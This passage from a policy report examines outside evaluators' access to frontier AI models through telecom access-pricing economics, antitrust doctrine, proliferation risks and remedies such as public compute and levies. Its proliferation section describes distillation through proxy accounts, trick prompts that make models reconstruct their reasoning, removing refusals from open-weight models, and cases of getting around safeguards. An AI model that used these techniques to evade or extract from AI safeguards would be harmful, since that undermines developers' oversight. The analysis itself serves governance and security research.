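where K is the cost of building the network with current technology, r is the yearly rate that covers wear and a normal return on capital, M is the yearly running cost and N is the number of lines.

The other rule, efficient component pricing, also compensates the owner for profit it loses by letting a competitor in:

a = c + (p − c − s) = p − s

Here c is the incremental cost of the line, p is the owner's retail price, and s is what the owner spends on retail work such as billing. The part in brackets is the opportunity cost, the profit the owner would have made by serving the customer itself.

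In a hypothetical town with 10,000 lines, building the network today would cost $6 million, the yearly rate is 12% and running costs are $240,000 a year. Under the first rule, the access price is ($720,000 + $240,000) ÷ 10,000, or $96 a year, which is $8 a month. If the owner charges customers $20 a month and spends $5 on billing and service, it makes $7 profit per customer after the $8 network cost. Efficient component pricing adds that profit to the network cost, so the access price is $8 + $7 = $15 a month.

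The $7 difference determines who can compete. A newcomer that spends $6 a month on billing has total costs of $14 under the first rule, so it can undercut the owner's $20 price. Under the second rule its costs are $21, so it stays out. A newcomer that spends only $4 can enter under either rule, but its costs under the second are $19, so it can undercut the owner by at most $1.

Supporters of efficient component pricing like this result because only companies that do the retail work more cheaply than the owner will enter. The owner also loses nothing when they do, which removes much of its motive for delay. But if the $7 is monopoly profit, the rule protects it. Under forward-looking cost, the rent can instead be too low to cover the owner's costs. If the owner spent $10 million on the network years ago, its costs on the same basis are $12 a month, but it has to rent out the line for $8.

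In hearings on American monopoly law, one participant proposed making a monopolist accept any offer that covered the monopoly profits it would lose, an idea similar to efficient component pricing. *Competition And Monopoly*, a report that the U.S. Department of Justice withdrew in 2009, describes the proposal. Efficient component pricing is difficult for a regulator because the owner chooses the retail price, p. An owner that raises p to $25 also raises the access price to $20, unless the regulator controls both.

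An evaluator of AI models uses chip time but doesn't take the developer's customers, so the two rules give about the same price when the developer has idle chips. The prices differ only when chips are short, because efficient component pricing then adds the revenue from the customers the developer turns away.

### Results in British broadband

Nardotto and colleagues had unusually detailed data on what happened after competitors got access. They counted each type of company's broadband customers at BT's exchanges every three months from December 2005 to December 2009. For their main estimates, they compared about 4,260 exchanges in England and Wales before and after the first competitor installed its own equipment, allowing for the national growth in broadband. As a check, they predicted entry from an exchange's size and its distance from the main network, which affect a competitor's costs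 but presumably not how much local people want broadband.

Competitors used the duty heavily. The share of exchanges with at least one unbundling competitor rose from 12% to 36%. These were mostly large exchanges, so by the end they served about 85% of British telephone lines. Unbundling competitors' share of broadband customers grew from 2% to 38%, largely because companies moved from bitstream to their own equipment. BT's retail share stayed at about a quarter. Smaller exchanges also became practical to enter, as the number of lines needed to attract one such competitor fell from about 29,000 in 2005 to about 11,000 in late 2009.

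Unbundling had a small and temporary effect on how many people bought broadband. At the end of 2007, it raised the share of lines with broadband by about 1.7 percentage points. Two years later, it lowered the share by an estimated 4.2 points. Nardotto and colleagues conclude that unbundling made people adopt broadband sooner but did not increase the number who eventually adopted it. Competition from cable, a separate network that Virgin Media had no duty to share, added roughly two points throughout.

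Unbundling had a clearer effect on quality. In about 920,000 speed tests from 2009, competitors that controlled the line were on average 19% faster than BT, after adjusting for things like distance from the exchange and time of day. They were 43% faster than bitstream connections. BT's own service was no faster where competitors had arrived, so the gain went to people who switched. Nardotto and colleagues had no price data, so they could not calculate whether customers gained overall.

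Bitstream and unbundling both gave competitors a legal right to use BT's network, but only those that could install their own equipment, under unbundling, improved on what BT offered. This difference seems the most useful result for anyone designing an access duty.

### Results for investment across Europe

The main objection to access duties is that owners will build less if they have to share. A competitor can wait to see whether a new service sells. If demand is weak, it rents or stays away, and the owner bears the loss. The competitor can build its own network if demand is strong, which leaves the owner with only part of the gain.

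*Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) tests whether access rules affect investment, using accounts from more than 70 telephone companies in 20 EU countries between 1997 and 2006. It scores each country from 0 to 1 by how many of five access rules the country had adopted, such as full unbundling and bitstream access. It measures investment by the change in each company's physical assets.

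Investment could also affect access rules, since a regulator might demand more sharing after a company has built a good network. Grajek and Röller therefore predicted each country's rules from its government's political positions and the rules in similar countries, two factors they assumed had no direct effect on telephone investment. They found no significant effect until they made this adjustment, after which stricter access rules reduced investment by the established companies and increased total investment by newcomers. Each newcomer invested less on average, but there were more of them.

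Grajek and Röller estimated the long-run effect of raising the score by 0.5, about as much as western European countries raised it between 1997 and 2002. In an average country, established companies would end up with €1.1 billion less infrastructure and newcomers with €444 million more. Across the EU, the net loss would be about €16.4 billion, or almost 23% of all the infrastructure.

That total is probably too high. Grajek and Röller measure changes in logarithms but read them directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. They report a 47% fall for established companies and a 96% rise for newcomers, but the exact conversions are a fall of about 37% and a rise of about 161%. With the same average assets, the loss is then about €880 million per country and the gain about €745 million, which makes a net loss of around €3.4 billion across the 25 countries then in the EU.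 The newcomers' figure is also imprecise, so the true net effect could be a gain.

The results also call for caution because the main estimates rest on 110 observations and the measure of physical assets includes land and offices. A former state monopoly that sold spare buildings would therefore appear to be cutting its network. In slides from 2011, Grajek and Röller disclose that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's established telephone company, initiated and supported the study. They also say they can't tell from their results whether access rules are good for society, because they did not study prices.

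Regulators tended to tighten access rules after the established company had invested more, and this finding may matter more than the total. A company that expects tighter rules has less reason to build, even if the current rules are mild.

The two studies don't conflict much. In both, newcomers invested, and British customers got faster connections even though BT did not respond by improving its own. The investment argument should also be weaker for evaluators than for competitors, because evaluators would use a small share of a developer's chips and would not resell the model.

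### The essential facilities test

Where no statute or regulator gives access, an American company can sue under antitrust law. Businesses are normally free to choose whom they deal with, but courts have made exceptions. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the Mississippi crossing at St Louis to admit other railways on nearly equal terms. In 1973 it ruled against a power company that refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns setting up their own supply.

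Lower courts developed these cases into the essential facilities doctrine. Stanford University's *The AT&T Breakup* lists the four things that MCI had to prove against AT&T:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

MCI won its claim to use AT&T's local lines. The Seventh Circuit found that laying millions of miles of duplicate cable to homes and offices would have been impractical, and that regulators would not have allowed it. The court also found that AT&T had given no legitimate business or technical reason for refusing access. But it rejected MCI's claim to use AT&T's long-distance lines, because building such lines was MCI's own business.

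The Supreme Court made these claims much harder in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. Trinko was a New York law firm that bought local telephone service from AT&T, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision*. The firm sued Verizon for giving AT&T and other competitors poor access to its network, conduct that regulators had already penalised.

The Court dismissed the case. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its competitors from investing, and that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms. It also feared that making competitors negotiate could help them collude. On the essential facilities doctrine, the Court found no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it here", as quoted in Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*. It added that the doctrine "serves no purpose" where access already exists, as it did under the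 1996 Act (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency*).

Legal writers still disagree about how much of the doctrine survives. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the Court for deferring to monopolists and casting doubt on established law. The Justice Department's withdrawn report went further than the Court by concluding that cases about simple refusals to deal with competitors should play no meaningful part in enforcement.

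### Applying the test to chips and models

| Element | A large chip cluster | A closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Control by a monopolist | Probably not, because several companies rent out clusters | Only if a court treats that one model as a market |
| Impossible to duplicate | Not for a rich competitor | A competitor can train a similar model, but nobody outside can copy this one |
| Denial to a competitor | Possible, with no public evidence so far | Developers refuse many requests, but rarely from competitors |
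| Access is feasible | Yes, unless the cluster is full | Yes, though the developer may have good reasons to refuse |

The first two elements are the main obstacle to claiming access to a cluster. CoreWeave and SpaceX have both built large clusters in recent years, so an owner could answer a competitor's claim as AT&T did over long-distance lines. A university can't afford to build one, but that doesn't show that nobody could reasonably duplicate it.

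The chips inside the cluster are a better target, because Nvidia has much more market power than any cloud company. Jing, a lawyer who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's AI investigation, points out that Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave and could favour them when chips are scarce. Jing knows of no public evidence that it has done so. Even with such evidence, a company that Nvidia had turned away would have to show, after *Trinko*, that Nvidia gave up profitable sales only to harm competitors. Nvidia could reply that it sold every chip it had.

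A court would probably put a closed model in the same market as competing developers' models, but it might accept a narrower market. In 1992 the Supreme Court let a jury consider Kodak's control of spare parts for its own copiers, because firms that repaired Kodak machines couldn't use another company's parts. An evaluator who has to test one particular model is in a similar position.

Kodak's repair firms, however, competed with Kodak for repair work, and this is where an evaluator's claim fails. METR doesn't sell a chatbot, and a university that studies Claude takes no customers from Anthropic. In *Trinko*, three of the nine justices would have dismissed the case simply because the law firm was a competitor's customer and not the competitor itself. A critic who buys nothing and sells nothing is further away still. (A rival developer that wanted to test the model would satisfy this element,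 but few people would call it independent.)

Evaluators would have a stronger case on feasibility, since developers already give some of them access. A developer could still claim a legitimate reason to refuse. The Seventh Circuit thought that a regulated telephone company could refuse a connection because of "concrete, articulable concerns for the public interest", if it held them in good faith. Refusing to give an unknown tester a model without safeguards would probably meet that standard. Refusing to say how the company divides its compute between safety and other research would be harder to defend on those grounds.

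Common carriage comes closest to protecting critics because it covers customers as well as competitors. A telephone company can't cut off a customer for criticising it, and a similar rule for AI would help researchers who risk losing their accounts. But it would entitle them only to the service every customer gets, which for a closed model means black-box access to the released version. Order 888 required transmission owners to offer others the terms they applied to their own wholesale sales. That is closer to the access embedded evaluators want, but FERC wrote the order for companies that trade electricity, and it gave nobody a right to inspect the utility.

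## Whether wider access would spread dangerous capabilities

A developer's most serious reason for refusing an outsider is that the access might help someone make a weapon or break into computers. This is the worry about capability proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI abilities to people who could misuse them. A dangerous ability can get out of a company in several ways:

- Someone steals the model's weights, or an approved recipient leaks them.
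- A malicious user poses as a researcher and gets the model's help with an attack.
- A tester publishes a finding that attackers can follow as instructions.
- A competitor collects the model's outputs and trains another model to imitate them, which is called distillation.
- Someone with enough cheap chips trains a similar model from scratch.

### Copying a model through its outputs

The largest alleged distillation case of 2026 went through ordinary commercial accounts. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies' advisory describes fake accounts, resellers that strip out identifying details, and a grey market of proxies that hide where requests come from. The agencies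 say Z.AI alone extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. A White House memo in April, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI*, had already mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly over computing power. The two governments disagree about whether distillation is legitimate, but any paying customer can use the channels the agencies describe.

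An evaluator's account can hold enough credit to distil a model. The credits that thieves took from METR in March, worth about $600,000, would have bought 24 billion output tokens at the price of Claude Opus 4.5. A company with that budget could buy the tokens itself, but not the raw chain of thought, which some evaluators can read and most customers can't. Distillers evidently value this reasoning, since according to the advisory they used trick prompts to get models to reconstruct it. Developers therefore have a better reason to control copies of raw chains of thought than to limit an evaluator's ordinary tokens.

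The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillers can't reproduce a model's full capabilities but can strip out its safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Tests of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 are consistent with that. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, and its British counterpart tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap, though Moonshot also has fewer chips than its American competitors.

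The measures against distillation could damage outside testing. The agencies suggest that providers secretly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, but tell legitimate researchers they are doing so. An evaluator who sends the same task 3,000 times may look like a distiller, and a provider can only tell the researchers it knows about. An academic with an ordinary account could publish results based on answers that the provider had deliberately made worse.

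Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports another fear, that rules against distillation could restrict open-weight models, even those built independently. If researchers lost access to Chinese models, their best open-weight substitute would be Amazon's Ergo, which lags almost twice as far behind the best closed models as Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

### Stolen keys and leaked weights

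The METR theft began with a researcher's app on a personal cloud machine. A flaw in the app switched off its login, and attackers found the machine and took the key. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to confidential ones. The thieves therefore got free use of models that anyone could pay for, but no new capability. Similar thefts also affect ordinary customers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions an organisation that lost nearly $1 million to one.

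The damage stayed small partly because METR sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity and restricts who can see the top two, which cover non-public models and developers' secrets. An incident in May came closer to exposing important information. Hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, a bug in METR's public website could have exposed unpublished records of its tests, including some from non-public models that staff had put in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher later reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had noticed it. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public website from its internal systems.

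The best-known leak of model weights involving approved researchers happened in 2023. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate protection against a leak. The complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, whereas it can cancel a stolen key as soon as it learns of the theft.

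### Restricted releases and withheld findings

Developers now keep some abilities from paying customers too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, access to its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws. TPI Media Group reported that OpenAI then limited its own cybersecurity model to a few partners. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. It planned to release the model broadly but reserve the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

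Access to Mythos was limited to a short list of approved users, but a small group of unauthorised people still got in, Miller (2026) reports in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. Restrictions also take tools away from defenders. After a US government order led Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June, 76 security experts signed an open letter of protest, according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

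Anthropic has treated dangerous findings differently depending on who could use them. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had already told the US government, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027.

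The December statement is a useful example for evaluators. It tells the public that the problem exists, which standards are unaffected and what to do, but gives an attacker little help beyond revealing that there is a problem to find. An evaluator could publish how often a model succeeded at a dangerous task without explaining how it did so. Regulators can reach most of the conclusions they need without knowing the method. The two companies also argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and outside testers could make the same argument about their own work.

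### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to weaken a dangerous ability before publishing a model's weights. In October 2026, Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The company aimed not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

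On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of the new hacking ability seems to have come with better coding in general, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model less useful.

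Still, the cuts kept the released version from being better at hacking than a model people could already download, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. How long this will last is uncertain, because anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough chips can try to train the missing skills back in.

### RUSI's framework for secure access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has made the most detailed attempt to match these risks to kinds of access. In a project funded by Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, governments and cybersecurity firms, mostly in workshops in late 2025. They considered only access to closed models by outside evaluators, excluding regulators and police.

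The framework has seven categories of risk. Four are forms of attack or misuse: stealing the model, learning enough about its training to build a similar one, tampering with it, and getting around its safeguards. The others are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

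Permission to change a model's internals rated as the riskiest kind of access, with high risks of tampering, getting around safeguards, real-world attacks and access that outlasts the project. Sending queries and seeing evaluation results carried the least risk overall, but queries still rated high for getting around safeguards, and attackers can learn from an evaluation report where a model's defences are weak.

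The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They describe the total risk of each kind of access, but a developer deciding on a request needs to know how much risk granting it would add. Any customer can try to get around a public model's safeguards, so giving an evaluator the same access adds very little risk, even though the framework rates that kind of access as high risk.

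RUSI's summary page for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* lists "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation" as its first recommendation. The full paper makes this conditional on good controls. Developers would let evaluators fine-tune models only in an isolated environment, make credentials expire automatically, and keep weights where nobody can export them. Developers and evaluators would share responsibility for vetting people, logging sessions and destroying data afterwards. Evaluators would undergo a security assessment before getting access, and would report any dangerous capability to the developer within an agreed number of hours.

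These recommendations favour evaluators more than one might expect from a developer-funded project. They would also cost evaluators money. A large evaluator can hire a security lead, as METR did, but a university group with four GPUs probably can't. Small groups may find it cheaper to work on the developer's equipment than to secure their own.

### Ranking the kinds of access

The table ranks six kinds of access by how much they add to what a paying customer can already do. It omits published findings because they can come from any of the six.

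| Access, from least to most added risk | What it adds | Main route it opens |
|---|---|---|
| API use with the usual safeguards | Free credits | Distillation |
| Rented compute for a research project | Chips to run and retrain open-weight models | Misuse of models that are already public |
| Internals viewed on the developer's premises | Knowledge of how the model works | Building a similar model |
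| Use without safeguards | Full answers to harmful requests | A malicious user posing as a researcher |
| Fine-tuning | The same, plus the chance to train in new harmful skills | A malicious user posing as a researcher |
| Weights handed over | All of the above, with no monitoring and no way to withdraw it | A leak |

The order in the table partly depends on the security controls. Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as high-risk for theft because someone could copy the weights. It ranks lower in the table because the ranking is for testers who work in a secure room and can't take files away. Those testers could still remember a training method, which would help a competitor much more than a terrorist.

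In RUSI's framework, much of the risk from fine-tuning is that a tampered model might reach other users. That can't happen if the tester changes a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards. The tester could still use the altered copy to do harm during the project.

Rented compute ranks low because research grants buy so little of it. The 32 chips priced earlier at about $10,750 a week would take about ten years to repeat the training run that DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million. They would take about 1,800 years to use $1 billion of chip time, roughly what GPT-5 cost to train. A researcher could use them to retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests within a week, but anyone else with $10,750 could already rent the same chips and do this.

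Making chips cheaper for everyone would help malicious buyers as well as universities. The earlier estimate implies that if competition eliminated Nvidia's margin, the same money would buy about 50% more chip time. The US government already treats chips as a route to dangerous capabilities. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in July it accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds that distillation could undercut those restrictions, because Chinese developers can build on American models' abilities. Breaking up the concentration of compute would therefore probably spread dangerous capabilities more than letting a few evaluators test closed models would.

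### How much risk a few evaluators add

The main objection to security-based refusals is that many other people already have similar or better access. Hurel and colleagues' own examples support this objection. A paying customer used Claude to help attack at least 17 organisations. Prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. Criminals built a hacking assistant called WormGPT from an open-weight model. Of the paper's main examples, only the LLaMA leak involved outsiders a developer had approved to study its model. But companies rarely disclose incidents, and few evaluators have had deep access for long, so the small number of known failures is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe.

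Suppose 300 employees can use a model without its safeguards, and the developer gives six evaluators the same access. If each person is equally likely to leak or misuse the model, the risk rises by 2%. If each evaluator is five times as likely as an employee to do so, it rises by 10%.

That calculation fits evaluators who use the company's equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does. An evaluator who keeps credentials or confidential data elsewhere also gives hackers another network to attack. If each such organisation had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% across five organisations and about 33% across twenty. A developer might therefore accept six visitors in its office and still object to sending credentials to twenty universities.

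Giving a vetted tester an ability that anyone can download in an open-weight model adds almost no risk. In CAISI's tests, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven, so unrestricted use of those closed models would still have helped an attacker in July. Three months later, Moonshot's next model scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test. Keeping an ability secret may therefore delay its spread by only a few months, though the delay can be valuable if defenders use it to fix security flaws.

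### When rare misuse justifies narrow access

Developers can reply that small probabilities matter when the harm is enormous. If access has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is $100 million, far more than the price of any evaluation described so far. Past incidents are also weak evidence about an event that may happen only once.

The reply is sound, but the same reasoning applies to the benefits of testing. Let *a* be the chance that access causes a catastrophe and *b* the chance that it prevents one, with losses *L*₁ and *L*₂. On this measure, the access is worth granting if

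b × L₂ > a × L₁

If misuse of a model and an undetected flaw in it would be about equally disastrous, the decision to give a tester access depends only on the probabilities. To justify a refusal, the developer then has to argue that the tester is more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one, not just that misuse would be terrible.

That argument gets stronger with each tester the developer admits. Suppose each team independently has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw. The first team brings the chance of detection to 50%, the second to 75% and the third to 87.5%. The tenth adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, but brings as much risk of a breach as the first. Real teams have different skills, so a tenth team that specialises in biology may find a flaw that nine software teams missed. Even so, a developer has good grounds to limit unrestricted use and fine-tuning to a few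 vetted teams when a model is much better at something dangerous than any model people can download.

The case for narrow access is strongest for biological weapons, because vaccines take longer to distribute than software patches. It is much weaker for ordinary use of a released model, because a researcher whose account was suspended could do little with the model that other customers can't. It is also weak for questions about how a company monitors its agents or divides its compute, since an evaluator can publish the answers without helping anyone build a weapon. Access to a closed model's weights is the hardest kind to defend, because testers could do most of the same work on the developer's machines.

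## Choosing a remedy and drafting its terms

Each remedy for limited outside testing lifts a different restriction. Public compute gives researchers chips to run and retrain open-weight models. Free accounts from developers reduce what researchers pay to use released closed models. A pool of credits funded by a levy on developers could pay for investigations that cost millions of dollars, without making evaluators rely on gifts. A non-discrimination duty would stop cloud companies from turning away critics and competitors. But if a developer refuses outsiders access to its unreleased models, logs or staff, only a duty to admit vetted evaluators would help.

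### Public compute

| Programme | Size | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR (US) | 1,360 H100-class chips in January 2026, plus older ones | US-based universities, non-profits and public bodies, and some small companies |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Undecided |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | £300 million; its largest machine opened in 2025 with 5,448 chips | UK-based researchers |
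| EuroHPC (EU) | €7 billion for 2021–2027; 15 "AI factories" by 2026 | Researchers, free of charge |

The British and European budget figures come from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the Californian scheme. It puts NAIRR's capacity at about 5,000 H100s, presumably because it also counts older and donated machines.

The National Science Foundation launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the pilot's chips by site. The 1,360 newest chips provide compute equal to about 0.08% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If all were free at once, 42 teams could have 32 each, enough to run a model the size of Amazon's Ergo, but in practice teams share the machines with other users. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators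 in its first two and a half years.

Evaluators are eligible for NAIRR resources. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* includes non-profits and lists AI safety as a focus area, and Dahan and colleagues give benchmarking existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example project. Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, hear back within three months, and then wait one to three weeks for an account. A smaller start-up grant takes about two weeks to review. These waits are reasonable for research on open-weight models, but too long for an evaluator who has one week with a model before its release.

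NAIRR also depends partly on the companies that evaluators want to study. OpenAI and Anthropic supply model access through it, and every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants can ask to keep their applications hidden from the companies only if they request nothing but government-funded machines, so Anthropic may see the plans of a group that requests credits to test Claude. In January, the contributions from Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and one of Nvidia's services were "on pause".

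NSF is now making the pilot permanent. By its count, the pilot has had over 800 research projects so far and has more than 25 private partners. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will run the website, coordinate providers and train users. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a separate programme that will start with ten regional hubs. If each hub got $10 million and spent it all on chips at $2 an hour each, it could run about 570 of them for a year.

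CalCompute has not been set up yet. The section of the California Government Code that creates it takes effect only when the legislature funds it. A 14-member consortium is supposed to design the scheme and report by 1 January 2027, but in May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition said that the consortium could not be formed without that funding. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* showed no report as of August. The law would let the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute, so it could come to depend on developers, as NAIRR does.

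### Free accounts from developers

In July 2026 OpenAI promised free access to its best models for 100,000 academics by the end of 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* presents the offer as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, connects it to cost cuts that OpenAI announced the same week, since a developer can give away more inference as it gets cheaper.

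Individual grants have since become less generous. The first participants got GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then OpenAI's top model, and could invite four collaborators. Under the November terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a newly approved researcher gets three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to a year, one for themselves and two for collaborators. At the usual $20 a month per seat, a full year is worth $720, slightly more than the $620 that 385 agent runs cost on GPT-5.

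OpenAI designed the programme for scientists who use AI in their research, so it is a poor fit for people who test AI. Applicants must be faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years in one of seven fields, such as biology, computer science or physics. A law professor or a METR employee would not qualify. A computer scientist would, but the published terms offer usage-limited ChatGPT seats, not API credits for thousands of automated runs. OpenAI may also study how participants use their accounts, so it could learn what a critic was working on.

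### A levy on developers

A levy would separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator. Each large developer would pay a fixed share of its revenue into a fund, and a public body would spend the money on credits, staff and human baselines. In Gujarat, paying pollution auditors from a central fund was one of the changes that led them to report more honestly.

The main choice is what to tax. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Governments can count chips fairly easily. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably accounted for less than half. More than half of a worldwide chip tax would therefore probably fall on other users, including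 the universities it was meant to help. A levy on revenue from frontier models would spare those users, but a company like Google could book the revenue under search or advertising. A levy on the compute that each developer uses for its frontier models would be harder to avoid, if auditors could check the figure.

### Antimonopoly and open-access proposals

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest legal case for regulating the structure of the AI industry. The two law professors divide the industry into chips, cloud services, models and applications. They find that a few companies dominate the layers beneath the booming market for applications, and propose tools that governments have long used on networks and utilities:

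- Structural separation keeps a company out of a neighbouring layer, so that a cloud company could not also sell models that compete with its tenants' models.
- Non-discrimination and open-access rules make a company serve everyone on the same terms, and rate regulation limits what it charges.
- Interoperability rules make it easier to combine or switch suppliers.
- A public option is a government-backed alternative, such as a public cloud.

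They would add industrial policy and cooperative governance. They also doubt that open-source models can fully replace other competition, because the people who build and run them still need chips and cloud services from the same few companies.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a speech to the European Parliament, draws similar conclusions from the history of the internet. Today's largest platforms grew because anyone could use open standards and networks, then closed their own systems to newcomers. To prevent a repeat in AI, the paper recommends non-discriminatory access at three chokepoints: data, compute and models, with compatible rules across democracies. Its concerns about compute are preferential access, bundling, long contracts and opaque prices. On models, it cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech that found closed models have about 80% of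 usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper.

Both proposals mainly concern companies that build products. Like common carriage, equal treatment could protect critics' accounts but would not open unreleased models to evaluators. Brookings also mentions that hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI altered access to GPT-3.5. Retiring a model also prevents researchers from repeating experiments on it, so requiring long notice before a shutdown would help both developers and researchers.

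A non-discrimination duty on cloud companies would help people who rent chips to study open-weight models. A cloud company would have to publish its prices and could not reserve unused chips for a developer it partly owns. A university would get fair access to chips but would still pay the going rate. Fair access may become more valuable, since Epoch AI expects that the leading labs could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

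Critics of such rules argue that companies will build less if they have to share, and the telecoms evidence gives this some support. The objection matters most for a general duty on clouds, which could give competitors chips that a company built for its own models. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that regulation can encourage innovation by the companies that depend on these layers, and that the current structure may be holding those companies back.

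Another objection is that the regulated companies could capture the regulator, since they know more than it does, may later employ its staff, and help write the rules. But Narechania and Sitaraman point out that waiting to regulate is risky too, because it gives AI companies time to entrench their economic and political power. A regulator is harder to capture if outsiders can check its work, for example by comparing how long each developer keeps evaluators waiting.

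Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI does not change too fast to regulate, because the basic technology and supply chain are fairly stable even though the products change quickly. That seems right for cloud services, where the three leaders' combined share has barely moved since 2023. The argument applies less well to testing, because a useful test can become obsolete within months. Legislators can therefore put rights and deadlines in the law and leave the choice of tests to evaluators. Narechania and Sitaraman also prefer rules set in advance to antitrust lawsuits. MCI's experience supports them, since its jury verdict came seven years after it postponed its routes.

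### Europe's rule for vetted researchers

The closest legal precedent for a duty to admit evaluators is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It lets researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use the data to study risks to society, such as threats to elections or children's health, and to check whether the companies' countermeasures work.

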